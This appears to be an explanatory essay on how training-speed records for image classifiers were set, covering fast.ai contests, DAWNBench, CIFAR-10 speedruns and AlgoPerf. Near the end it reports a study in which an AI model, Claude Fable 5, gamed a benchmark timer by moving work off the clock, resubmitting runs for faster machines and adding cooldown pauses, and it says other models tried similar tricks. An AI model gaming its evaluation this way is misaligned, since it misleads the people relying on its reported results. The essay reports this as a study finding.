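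Bello and colleagues got better results with ResNet-152. When trained with a 400-epoch version of their recipe, the network improved on all five of their other tasks, including from 85.5% to 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.0 to 78.2 on one segmentation benchmark. Their baseline had run for only 90 epochs, so extra computation may again have helped. For someone who plans to fine-tune a network on their own pictures, a recipe's ImageNet score is a rough guide at best, and trying two or three pretrained copies is likely to be more informative.

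## Classroom experiments and leaderboards at fast.ai

Retraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet can occupy several GPUs for days, so few people can repeat those experiments. fast.ai's courses use datasets on which a student can train a network in minutes, so a class can try hundreds of ideas in a few weeks. The results are harder to interpret, because students often change several things at once and many of the gains they report are no larger than the differences between identical runs.

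### Fashion-MNIST in Lesson 18

In *Lesson 18*, Howard writes a Fashion-MNIST classifier from scratch and improves it step by step. He reached his best five-epoch score, 92.7%, in December 2022, according to DockYard's *Join the Elixir FashionMNIST Challenge* (2023).

| Change | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network with four convolutional layers | 5 | 90.6% |
| One more layer, with more channels | 5 | 91.7% |
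| Residual blocks, as in ResNet | 5 | 92.2% |
| Larger first filters and twice the channels | 5 | 92.7% |
| Longer training | 20 | 92.4% |
| Random crops and flips | 20 | 93.8% |
| Test-time augmentation with a mirrored copy | 20 | 94.2% |
| Random erasing and a longer run | 50 | 94.6% |

Howard kept the one-cycle schedule and the five epochs throughout, so the gains in the first four rows came from the architecture. They total 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.9 points from everything after them.

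The later gains came from technique and computation together. Training for 20 epochs without augmentation lowered accuracy because the network was memorising the training pictures, 99.9% of which it got right. With crops and flips, 20 epochs gave 93.8%. Howard did not try weight decay as a remedy, arguing that batch normalisation can scale the shrunken weights back up. A student later got 94.2% from an 18-layer ResNet both with and without weight decay, which fits his argument.

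Howard also made the network smaller without losing accuracy. Removing the largest block cut the weights from 4.9 million to 1.2 million. Replacing the first block with a single convolution then cut the multiplications per picture from 18.3 million to 13.3 million. The removed convolution had only 6,400 weights, but the network used each one at 784 positions in the picture. By the usual counting rule, training the final network for five epochs takes about 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of a standard ImageNet run.

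### The students' entries

Howard then invited his students to beat him in a forum thread, *A challenge for you all*. They could use only techniques that the class had first written from scratch. One participant, christopherthomas, holds the best score at all three lengths:

| Epochs | Howard | Best student entry | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 94.2% | 95.7% | 26% |
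| 50 | 94.6% | 95.8% | 22% |

The winning entries combined many people's ideas. Dropout brought the five-epoch score to 93.0%. Another student reached about 93.4% with a sampler that skipped the 10% of training images with the lowest loss and showed the 10% with the highest loss twice. Smaller batches, dropout and Mish (a smooth replacement for ReLU) raised that to 94.0%. Test-time augmentation and further tuning of the sampler and starting weights raised it to 94.5%.

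The last few tenths of a percentage point also came with changes to the network. All three winning entries used 256 to 320 filters in every block after the first. The participant first thought he had enlarged the network, but then noticed in *A challenge for you all* that the 256-filter version had 5.4 million weights, compared with 13.3 million before. It still almost certainly needed more arithmetic, because the extra filters were in early blocks, which work on the largest grids. Rival entries at 94.6% and 94.7% used a different architecture, ConvMixer, and the 94.7% entry was one layer deeper than the other.

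Another student enlarged the pictures from 28 to 64 pixels a side and used better starting weights. *A challenge for you all* records that a ready-made 18-layer ResNet then reached 94.2%, compared with the 92.0% Howard had got from the same design in five epochs. Enlarging the pictures adds no detail, but it multiplies the number of pixels, and roughly the amount of arithmetic, by about five.

A limit on epochs fixes how many pictures the network sees during training, but entrants can still use more computation on each picture, so these scores are weak evidence about technique alone. The limit also favours small batches. Reducing the batch from 1,024 pictures to 256 raises the number of steps in five epochs from about 290 to 1,170, while the forward and backward passes use the same number of FLOP.

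A time limit would have rewarded faster code instead. The student who enlarged the pictures also rewrote the winning five-epoch notebook so that the processor no longer waited for data, which cut the running time from 566 seconds to 131.

### The Imagewoof record

In 2019 a group of forum members set out to beat the five-epoch leaderboard record on Imagewoof, a dog-breed dataset, with images 128 pixels wide. The record was 55.25% accuracy. *Meet Mish* reports that ten runs with the group's changes averaged 74.9% and that the best reached 78%.

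*How we beat the 5 epoch ImageWoof leaderboard score* lists the main changes. The group replaced Adam with Ranger, one-cycle with the flat-then-cosine schedule, and ReLU with Mish. They added a self-attention layer, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other, and widened one of the first layers. They also made the 128-pixel pictures directly from the full-size photographs instead of from 160-pixel copies. That change alone added about 2 points, because shrinking a picture only slightly tends to blur it.

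Results from several threads can be used to estimate how much each step contributed to the 20 points. The estimates are rough because different members ran the tests with slightly different code.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old leaderboard entry | 55.25% | not stated |
| Adam and one-cycle, run again | 61.25% | 20 |
| Sharper pictures and a wider early layer | about 66% | 5 |
| Ranger and flat-then-cosine | about 68% | 5 |
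| Mish | 73.5% | 5 |
| Self-attention | 74.9% | 10 |

The first 6 points came from running the old method again. The 61.25% figure appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Over9000 optimizer*, a copy of one member's test results. The new optimiser and schedule, the only new training methods in the list, account for about 2 points, or a tenth of the total. That gain depended on when the learning rate began to fall. In the 20-run tests, Ranger scored 59.46%, below Adam, when the fall began halfway through the run. The 2-point lead in *Meet Ranger* came after a member delayed the fall until 72% of the way through the run.

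A fault in fast.ai's example script probably explains part of the weak baseline. The script adjusted the learning rate for any batch size other than 256, so on one GPU with batches of 64 it silently divided the chosen rate by four. *ImageNette/Woof Leaderboards* reports 82.9% accuracy on Imagenette with the fault and 85.36% at the intended rate, over ten runs each. On Imagewoof at 256 pixels, the correction raised the baseline from 81.8% to 83.9%, according to *Meet RAdam*. The member who found the fault had a leaderboard entry of 85.7%, so the correction cut his lead over the baseline from 3.9 points to 1.8.

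Mish's contribution is doubtful. *Meet Mish* reports one member's tests, in which Mish beat ReLU by 4.6 points over five runs each. Another member then noticed that the code used starting weights meant for Leaky ReLU. He changed the setting to plain ReLU and got 75.7% with ReLU and 74.1% with Mish, and concluded that the mistake had put ReLU at a disadvantage. But when *How we beat the 5 epoch ImageWoof leaderboard score* retested the correction, an 18-layer network scored 62.75% with it and 63.04% without it, over 20 runs each.

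Something else must have differed between the two comparisons of Mish and ReLU. The first used the library's standard network for ReLU and a separately written one for Mish, and their early layers may have had different widths. The second comparison gives no reason to prefer Mish.

Experimenters can also add computation by accident. In 2020 a forum member thought that a new type of layer had raised 80-epoch accuracy on Imagewoof to 91.44%. He then found that he had forgotten to shrink the picture in the first layer, so the whole network needed about four times as much computation. The ordinary network with the same omission reached 91.21%.

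### How many runs a comparison needs

Single runs on these datasets are unreliable. *Imagenette/ Imagewoof Leaderboards*, another forum thread, lists 12 identical five-epoch runs on Imagewoof whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 65.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The held-out set had only 500 pictures at the time. In *Meet Ranger*, Howard proposed holding out half the pictures so that people would need fewer repeated runs, but fast.ai settled on 30% in December 2019.

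Fashion-MNIST has 10,000 test pictures and its scores vary less, but the gains that students were chasing were smaller too. One of them designed a version of one-cycle that holds the learning rate at its peak for 30% of the run. He compared it with the regular schedule over five runs each:

| | Regular schedule | New schedule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before test-time augmentation | 93.96% | 94.22% | 0.26 |
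| After test-time augmentation | 94.28% | 94.44% | 0.16 |

A t-test compares such a difference with the amount of chance variation in it:

t = difference / √(variance A / 5 + variance B / 5)

The variances before test-time augmentation were 0.023 and 0.032, so t = 0.26 / 0.105, or about 2.5. With five runs on each side, t has to exceed 2.31 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so this difference just passes. After test-time augmentation, t is 0.16 / 0.089, or about 1.8, which falls short, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.37 points. The new schedule probably helps a little, but either row of the table would be misleading on its own.

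A rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain:

runs of each version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / gain)²

Detecting a gain of 0.16 points takes about 12 runs of each schedule if the standard deviation is 0.14. Detecting a 2-point gain on Imagewoof takes about 19, given the spread of the 12 baseline runs.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as gains shrink. Keller Jordan, one of Muon's developers, has estimated that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs. A standard deviation of 0.14 points gives the same number. The average of 133 runs then has a standard error of 0.14 / √133, or 0.012 points. A gain of 0.02 points is 1.65 standard errors, the 5% threshold for a one-sided test. This assumes the baseline's accuracy is known exactly. If it isn't, the baseline needs many runs as well.

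Howard asked everyone to use the same random seed, but this only hides the variation. One student ran a classmate's notebook with the same seed on a different cloud service and got a lower score. He then tried other seeds until he came close to the original result. Much of the variation seems to come from random augmentation and dropout. When christopherthomas removed both from one network, six runs all scored between 92.5% and 92.6%, about two points lower than before.

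### Choosing by the test score

The students reported accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST test set and used those scores to decide what to try next. If a student tries 20 changes that make no difference, and scores vary by 0.16 points between runs, the best of the 20 will be about 0.3 points above the true level on average. When another student reran the winning five-epoch notebook without changes, it scored 94.51% instead of 94.9%. The faster rewrite reached 94.74%. Someone else later reported 95.0% after small changes to the settings, but that gain could easily be luck.

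Rerunning a notebook can show whether a result was a lucky run, but not whether the training choices suit only the 10,000 test pictures. For example, christopherthomas noticed that accuracy was often higher on mirrored test pictures, so he raised the chance of flipping a training picture from 50% to between 60% and 75%. The pattern he noticed may be a real property of the dataset or an accident of the test set. Holding back 10,000 of the 60,000 training pictures for such decisions would have settled the question with little extra work.

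Neither problem comes close to explaining the students' full 2.2-point lead over Howard at five epochs, but both matter a great deal for the last few tenths of a point, particularly because the remaining errors are difficult. One student looked at the mistakes of a network with 94.3% accuracy and found that it most often confused shirts with T-shirts. He thought he would make some of the same mistakes.

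### Whether five-epoch gains last

After the Imagewoof record, a forum member asked whether the new methods raised final accuracy or only reached the same accuracy sooner. He also wondered how many published improvements are "secretly just training longer". A participant in *FastGarden*, a similar contest, doubted that choices made for five epochs and 12,000 pictures carry over to practical work. Howard warns Imagenette entrants that the best five-epoch methods often don't scale well to more epochs.

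The forum's tests largely support the doubters. The table shows the gain in percentage points on Imagewoof, except for the 80-epoch comparison in the last row, which used Imagenette. RangerLars is Ranger with an extra rule that adjusts the step size for each layer.

| Change | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention added | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Mish instead of ReLU | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
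| RangerLars instead of Adam | 2.6 | 0.9 | Adam ahead |

The evidence is best for self-attention, which had ten runs of each version at every training length. Its benefit would shrink somewhat anyway, because a better-trained network has fewer errors left to remove, but the share of errors it removed also fell, from 15% at five epochs to 4% at 80. The evidence from the other two 80-epoch comparisons is weaker. The Mish comparison had three runs of each version and used a different optimiser from the shorter tests, and the RangerLars comparison had only two of each.

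The slower methods also had an unfair advantage in the short contests. In *ImageNette/Woof Leaderboards*, an epoch took 32 to 33 seconds with RangerLars and 20 with Adam, so Adam could have run for eight epochs in the time RangerLars needed for five. Part of the delay may have come from code that kept some of the weights off the GPU.

The member who had proposed self-attention ran a much fairer test. He tried seven learning rates for the ordinary 18-layer network and kept the best. He then trained that network for 50 epochs and the version with self-attention for 47, so that both took about nine and a half minutes. Over 20 runs each, average accuracy was 84.98% without self-attention and 85.67% with it. The gain of 0.7 points is modest but more convincing than most of the larger ones, because the baseline was well tuned and had slightly more time.

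Short contests can also make useful methods look ineffective. The student who enlarged the Fashion-MNIST pictures saw no benefit from augmentation in five epochs, although crops and flips had been essential to Howard's 20-epoch result. Mixup and stochastic depth would probably fail a five-epoch test too.

People keep running short tests mainly because of cost. The member who wrote up the Imagewoof record had already spent a good deal on rented GPUs for five-epoch runs and didn't plan to pay for as many 80-epoch runs. He saw the short tests as a first filter, which seems reasonable if the ideas that pass then get a longer run against an equally well-tuned baseline.

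### Practising on Imagenette

Howard still recommends these small contests for learning. In May 2025 he suggested Imagenette speed-running to Vishal Bakshi, a fast.ai student who was puzzled by the effect of batch size on a small language model. Howard advised "small targeted iterations changing one thing at a time" over large tables of results.

Bakshi, in *Initial Experiments with Imagenette*, started with a table anyway. He trained three networks for five epochs at several learning rates:

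| Network | Weights | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | 11.2 million | 61.7% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| 34-layer ResNet | 21.3 million | 64.5% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| 50-layer ResNeXt variant | 25.6 million | 65.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

Each result comes from a single run, so the differences between networks in the last column mean very little. The learning rate clearly matters more. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 added 14 to 17 points, while more than doubling the number of weights added at most 0.6 points at the best rate. fastai's learning-rate finder had suggested rates between 0.0005 and 0.002, well below the best one in the table. Bakshi also cut his 128-pixel training pictures from the 160-pixel copies, which may have lowered his accuracy somewhat, as it had on Imagewoof.

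## Contests for the fastest training

fast.ai's classroom contests fix the number of epochs and compare accuracy. Speed contests do the opposite. Everyone trains on the same pictures until the network reaches the same accuracy, and the fastest or cheapest run wins. Extra epochs then no longer help, because each one takes time. But the time also depends on the processors, the code and the network, so a record measures technique alone only if the rules hold all of those fixed.

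The best-known early contest was DAWNBench, which researchers at Stanford University opened in November 2017. Its image targets were 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's first five guesses. Entrants could use any hardware, software, architecture and training method.

Most earlier benchmarks counted pictures processed per second, which can mislead. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MLPerf, a later contest that fixes the network. On 80 machines instead of one, ResNet processed 28.2 times as many pictures per second but reached the target accuracy only 21.6 times as fast, because the larger batches needed 82 epochs instead of 63.

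### CIFAR-10 in under three minutes

fast.ai decided to enter ten days before the April 2018 deadline, mainly to see whether the one-cycle schedule worked as well as Smith claimed. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25; and CIFAR10 for USD 0.26*, describes how the CIFAR-10 time fell:

| Entry | Time to 94% |
|---|---|
| Leader when fast.ai joined | a little over an hour |
| ResNet-50 with one-cycle | about 15 minutes |
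| A version of ResNet-18 | 10 minutes |
| A different final pooling layer, by the student Ben Johnson | 6 minutes on one GPU |
| A wider ResNet-34 on eight GPUs | under 3 minutes |

The organisers' own first entry, a 164-layer ResNet on one older GPU, took 2 hours and 31 minutes. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, gives fast.ai's final time as 2 minutes 54 seconds, which is 52 times faster. The lowest cost fell from $8.35 to $0.26.

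Very little of this measures technique alone. The first step introduced one-cycle, but Howard doesn't describe the previous leader's network or hardware. The next two steps changed the architecture. The last one mostly added hardware. Eight GPUs running for 2.9 minutes use 23 GPU-minutes, almost four times as many as Johnson's entry used. fast.ai had also widened the network because narrower ones didn't fully use eight GPUs. Moving to several GPUs required new tuning too, since settings that worked on one tended to make the gradients explode on eight.

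### ImageNet on one machine

The group entered the contest because of one-cycle's very high learning rates, but these failed on ImageNet. It therefore turned to progressive resizing and trained ResNet-50 in just under three hours.

| Entry | Hardware | Time | Official cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ResNet-50 | one TPU machine | 8 h 53 min | $58.53 |
| Intel | 128 machines without GPUs | 3 h 26 min | |
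| fast.ai, ResNet-50 | one machine with eight V100 GPUs | 2 h 58 min | $72.50 |
| Google, ResNet-50 | half a "pod" of TPUs | 30 min | |

Howard puts the cost of the fast.ai run at $25, while the official DAWNBench figure for the same run is $72.50. The figures differ only because DAWNBench charged every entry the normal hourly price, and fast.ai had rented spare machines at a discount. At the official prices, Google's entry was the cheapest, at $49.30, using AmoebaNet, a network found by automated search. Whether fast.ai or Google trained on ImageNet for less therefore depends on which prices are used.

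Software also affects training time. Google's ResNet-50 entry had taken 12 hours and 26 minutes on the same hardware with a slightly older version of TensorFlow, so the update alone made training 1.4 times faster.

*ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, a set of slides about fast.ai's next record, allows a rough estimate of technique's share. The slides list a January 2018 entry that took 14 hours on eight V100s, the same number and kind of chip that fast.ai used in April. It processed about 2,000 pictures a second, or about 79 epochs in total. An improved version of fast.ai's program needed only 33 epochs and finished in less than two hours, so it processed at least 5,900 pictures a second. The sevenfold speed-up combines a factor of 2.4 from fewer epochs with a factor of about 2.9 from faster processing.

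The first factor is mostly technique, since according to the slides a well-tuned learning-rate schedule kept the number of epochs low. The second is a mixture of better code, half precision and smaller pictures. The program processed 17,000 pictures a second at the smallest size, 5,800 at the middle size and 3,300 at the largest. Its average speed was probably not much above its speed at the middle size, so the large pictures at the end took up most of the time saved on the small ones. If so, progressive resizing helped mainly by reducing the number of epochs.

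Half precision sped up training less than the V100's specifications suggest. The chip's tensor cores are in theory eight times as fast as its ordinary arithmetic, but Coleman and colleagues found that fast.ai's program spent about 85% of its time on steps that did not use them. If the other 15% would have taken eight times as long without the tensor cores, they only halved the total time. Half-precision numbers also take less time to move in and out of memory, which probably sped up the remaining steps somewhat.

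### Eighteen minutes on 128 GPUs

In August 2018 Howard, his former student Andrew Shaw, and Yaroslav Bulatov of the US Defense Department's innovation unit trained ResNet-50 to the same accuracy in 18 minutes. They rented 16 machines with eight V100s each, 128 in total. Google's pod entry had taken 30 minutes with the same number of processors.

Some of the new speed came from changes in method. The biggest single saving Howard reports, 23%, came from testing on whole rectangular pictures. The team saved another couple of epochs by no longer applying weight decay to the batch-normalisation layers. Tong He and colleagues had found no gain in accuracy from a similar change, so this saving may be specific to fast.ai's recipe.

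The rest came from using more machines, though not very efficiently. A two-hour run divided perfectly among 16 machines would take 7.5 minutes. At the 85% efficiency given in the slides, it would take about 9 minutes, but the actual run took 18. When Coleman and colleagues reran the fast.ai entries, communication between machines took up more than half of each epoch. The larger batches also needed more epochs. Together, the communication time and extra epochs fit the 18-minute result much better than the 85% figure does.

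The 18-minute run used 38 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for the three-hour run in April. It cost about $40 at the discounted price and would have cost about $117 at DAWNBench's price.

Neither figure includes the work of finding the training recipe. According to *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, the project spent $100,000 in cloud credits on trial-and-error tuning, enough to pay for the record run 2,500 times. The slides also describe the resulting schedule as specific to ImageNet.

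### Howard's claim and Clark's

Howard concluded from the April results that "algorithmic creativity is more important than bare-metal performance." He argued that the real advances of his 25 years in machine learning, such as dropout, batch normalisation and ReLU, had come from doing things differently. He also worried that easy access to huge machines was making his friends at Google and OpenAI less creative, and that people without such machines were needlessly giving up on research.

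Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, took the opposite view after the Chinese company Tencent trained an ImageNet classifier in under seven minutes on 2,048 GPUs. Clark wrote that, despite the industry's talk of democratisation, "advantages accrue to people with big computers". Howard replied that people had been saying this for 25 years and that it had never been true. He said that very few of the ideas in current use had come from the people with the biggest computers, and that anyone could now rent a large machine by the hour.

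The contest offers some evidence that both method and hardware mattered. The better method won among teams with similar hardware, but when several teams had good methods, the one with the most hardware won. fast.ai trained faster on a single machine than Intel did on 128, though Intel's machines had no GPUs. Petrik reports that fast.ai's machine also ran faster than NVIDIA had advertised for the same eight chips. But Google's pod was six times faster than that machine, fast.ai needed 128 GPUs to overtake the pod, and Tencent's larger cluster was faster still.

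Howard and Clark were also partly discussing different questions, since Howard's examples concern who invents new methods and Clark was writing about who benefits from them. A small group can invent progressive resizing, but a company with 2,048 GPUs can use it the following week. Renting GPUs removes some of the company's advantage, but $100,000 of credits is a lot of money for most students.

### One GPU, 94%

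Later competitors for the CIFAR-10 record also standardized the hardware, and most now report times on a single NVIDIA A100, the successor to the V100. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) starts the clock when the program first gets access to the training images and stops it when the program has classified the test images. Average accuracy over many runs must be at least 94%, roughly the score Karpathy got when he classified the images by hand in 2011.

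Jordan treats one A100 as worth about 2.5 V100s. That makes it possible to put the older records on the same scale:

| Record | Hardware | Time | In A100-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast.ai, 2018 | 8 V100s | 174 s | about 560 |
| David Page, 2019 | 1 V100 | 26 s | 10.4 |
| Last DAWNBench winner | 8 V100s | 10 s | 32 |
| tysam-code, 2023 | 1 A100 | 6.3 s | 6.3 |
| Jordan, 2024 | 1 A100 | 3.29 s | 3.29 |
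| Jordan with Muon, 2024 | 1 A100 | 2.59 s | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | 1 A100 | 1.98 s | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1 A100 | 1.828 s | 1.828 |

The last DAWNBench winner was a modified version of Page's program. It won by using eight chips and took three times as much processor time as the original.

Jordan began with a small network of seven convolutional layers and an already well-tuned recipe, and then added one feature at a time:

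| Feature added | Epochs to 94% | Seconds | Saving in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 18.3 | |
| Whitening in the first layer | 21 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Later layers start by copying their input | 18 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| Higher learning rate for batch-normalisation shifts | 13.5 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Lookahead | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Six views of each test picture instead of two | 10.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
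| Alternating flips | 9.9 | 3.83 | 0.4 |
| Compiled code | 9.9 | 3.29 | 0.5 |

Nearly all of these features count as technique, and most of them are choices of starting weights, learning rate or augmentation. The compiled code only makes better use of the chip, and the several minutes it takes to prepare don't count towards the time. The six views change how the program tests the network. Without averaging over views, the final network scores 93.2%, so if a contest banned averaging, the program would need a longer run.

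The ladder also measures the separate effect of Lookahead, which cuts the number of epochs by 11%. Students at fast.ai had tested it only together with another optimiser.

#### Whitening

Whitening, an idea that Jordan took from Page and tysam-code, saves more than everything else put together. The first layer looks at patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which contain 12 numbers because each pixel has three colours. Neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, so the 12 numbers mostly rise and fall together, and the differences between them, which mark edges, are small. Whitening recombines the numbers into 12 uncorrelated values and scales them so that all vary by the same amount:

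value = (direction · patch) / √(variance of the patches along that direction)

The directions are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along the direction of their sum and 0.1 along the direction of their difference. Whitening divides the component along each direction by its standard deviation, 1.38 for the sum and 0.32 for the difference, which makes edges as prominent as overall brightness.

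This probably helps because gradient descent learns slowly from inputs that hardly vary. The program computes the 12 filters from the training pictures, adds a negative copy of each so that the activation function doesn't discard information, and leaves all 24 unchanged for the rest of the run.

#### Alternating flips

Jordan's own invention is a small change to flipping. Random flips leave about half the pictures facing the same way in two consecutive epochs, so two epochs of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures contain, on average, about 75,000 of the 100,000 possible versions. Jordan flips pictures at random only in the first epoch and then alternates each picture's direction, so every two consecutive epochs contain all 100,000.

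This raised accuracy from 93.92% to 94.01% with the same length of training, a gain so small that only a very large number of runs could confirm it. Jordan compared the two methods in 24 set-ups on CIFAR-10, with 400 runs of each, and alternating did better in every set-up.

On ImageNet, the benefit depended on the cropping. With mild crops, alternating flips raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 64.50% to 64.93%. With the usual strong crops, alternating flips made no clear difference, but neither did flipping images in the first place, since accuracy was 66.54% with random flips and 66.78% with none.

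### Savings that add

Jordan also tested whether each feature saves a fixed number of epochs or a fixed percentage. Making the later layers copy their input cut the whitened baseline from 21 epochs to 18. Removing the same feature from the finished recipe added 2.9 epochs, raising it from 9.9 to 12.8. If the saving were a fixed percentage, removing the feature would have added only about 1.7 epochs. The other features also saved a roughly fixed number of epochs, except for the extra test views.

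So the same feature appears to give a 14% improvement when it is added first and a 23% improvement when it is added last. A percentage for a single technique means little without the recipe it was added to, and multiplying percentages from different experiments can give the wrong total. The number of epochs saved, however, is nearly the same in either order here, which makes it easier to divide the credit than it was for ResNet-50's accuracy gains. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no recipe can need fewer than zero epochs. The test also did not include whitening.

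Jordan also compares his result with the 2011 record on CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 80.5%, which took 26 times as many FLOP. His method lowers the error rate from 19.5% to 6% with less computation and the same pictures, so he attributes the improvement entirely to algorithmic progress.

That seems right, since the term also covers architecture, such as batch normalisation, which dates from 2015. The factor of 26 also understates the saving in one respect, because the 2011 method might never have reached 94%.

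Other results from the same project show how much of a speedup comes from doing less computation. *cifar10 airbench*, Jordan's page for the code, lists a standard ResNet-18 run that reaches 96% in seven minutes with 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. His own program reaches 96% in 27.3 seconds with 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. It is 15 times faster but uses only about a tenth of the FLOP, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from using the chip better. Part of the tenfold saving comes from using a different network rather than from training technique.

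### From 3.29 seconds to 1.83

Jordan and colleagues credit Muon with the next record, 2.59 seconds. That record took 19% fewer FLOP and 21% less time than the previous one, so most of the speedup came from using less computation. The company Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds.

In 2026 researchers tested whether the AI models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could improve on Hiverge's program. They gave each model the program and tools for running experiments, but no access to the internet. Each model had five attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt.

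Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's program. When they started from Jordan's program, they cut the measured time by about 23%, but mostly by shortening the training schedule. The researchers had lengthened that schedule to make sure the starting program reached 94% accuracy.

Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, 7.6% faster than Hiverge, by introducing progressive resizing. Its program starts with pictures of 24 × 24 pixels, moves to 28 × 28 after a few epochs and finishes at the full 32 × 32. A 24-pixel picture has 56% as many pixels as a full one, so the early steps take much less computation, which more than makes up for a slightly longer schedule. The researchers confirmed the time over 200 runs. The winning program also included faster low-level code, so resizing may not account for all of the 7.6%.

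fast.ai had used the same idea on ImageNet eight years earlier, but nobody had put it into the public series of CIFAR-10 records. Four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of it. Opus 4.8 had listed it among its ideas too, and never tried it.

The timer had shown a much bigger improvement of 22%. About two thirds of that was gaming:

- Fable 5 prepared all the augmented pictures before the clock started, although the original program did this work on the clock. With that change the time would have been 1.766 seconds.
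- It resubmitted the same program again and again in the hope of landing on a faster machine. This could bring the time down to 1.726 seconds.
- It made the program wait for 60 seconds before each timed run so that the chip could cool down, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

The other two models also tried to change what the timer measured, though less often and less cleverly. In its notes, Fable 5 separated its "genuine" speed-ups from the timer tricks, but it didn't seem to regard the tricks as cheating. Much of the gaming began after Fable 5 had declared the work finished and received an automatic message to keep going.

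Human entrants can use these tricks as well as AI. They can pick a fast machine or move work out of the timed part, and Jordan's rules explicitly allow a warm-up run on dummy data. Two training times are comparable only if somebody has checked what each includes.

Prime Intellect ran AI agents in a similar contest for small language models and found that they were very good at tuning and combining methods but depended on human records for new ideas. Fable 5's result falls somewhere between combining known methods and finding a new idea, because it put an old idea to a new use.

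### Holding the network fixed as well

The CIFAR-10 contestants can change both the network and the training method. AlgoPerf, a competition run by the industry group MLCommons, fixes the hardware and the networks. Entrants choose only the rule for updating the weights, including its settings and schedule, and the size and contents of each batch.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first round, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. The eight tasks included speech recognition, translation and two ImageNet networks, and every entry ran on eight V100 GPUs. In the main division, entrants could try five settings on each task and keep the fastest. The baseline was NAdamW, a close variant of AdamW.

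| Entry | Average time saved |
|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 27% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 24% |
| Generalized Adam | 11% |
| NAdamW with a repeating learning-rate cycle | 11% |
| NAdamW with averages of recent weights | 8% |
| NAdamW with a running average of all weights | −9% |

Shampoo, the winner, is related to Muon. For each weight matrix it keeps two running totals, L and R, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together. If G is the current gradient, the step is

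new W = old W − learning rate × L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

If the totals held only the current gradient, the last part would reduce to U Vᵀ, which is Muon's step without momentum. Shampoo's steps take more arithmetic than Adam's, but the 28% saving is in real time, so it already accounts for that extra work.

Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the falling learning rate with an average of the weights, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. It also won the second division, which allows no outside tuning, and saved 8% compared with that division's baseline.

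In these averages, Kasimbeg and colleagues counted an entry that missed the target as having finished just as time ran out, which makes unreliable methods look faster than they are. CASPR Adaptive comes third in the table although it got a valid time on only four of the eight tasks, and it came eighth on the competition's official score.

The gains also vary widely between tasks. Shampoo cut the baseline's time by about half on the ImageNet vision transformer, but by only 5% on one of the speech tasks. On ResNet-50, the most studied network in the field, any saving is hard to measure. Only Generalized Adam reliably reached the target of 77.4% accuracy, with 3% of the time to spare. Shampoo and the baseline each reached it in at least one of five repetitions and just missed it in the others. Generalized Adam could switch between Adam-like methods and plain SGD with momentum, so its result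 may owe little to new optimisers.

A second round supports this. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 13 entries on nine tasks with four A100s, and each entry had to use a single group of settings for all of them. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The second-place entry was meant to test a newer optimiser, AdEMAMix, but its settings gave the new part almost no effect, so it was effectively well-tuned AdamW. None of the 13 entries reached the ResNet-50 target.

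When the ResNet-50 target was lowered by a tenth, to about 69.7%, the fastest entry reached it in 11% of the time allowed, while the older NAdamW baseline took 43%. Newer methods can therefore look four times as fast at an easy target without having a measurable advantage at a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu found that savings tend to grow as the target gets harder. The opposite happened here, perhaps because none of the entries had been tuned for ResNet-50.

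Muon came sixth, which seems to conflict with its success on CIFAR-10. Tuning explains much of the difference. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers. Muon was the fastest of the four when each optimiser used its best setting for each task, averaging 1.97 against 1.51 for NAdamW. With one setting for all tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. In a speed contest on a single dataset, people have years to find the best setting, which suits a method like Muon particularly well.

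Even when the hardware and networks are fixed, the code affects the score. In the 2026 round, Muon's official score was 0.42 with code that divided its extra arithmetic among the four GPUs, and 0.38 with code that repeated all of it on each GPU.

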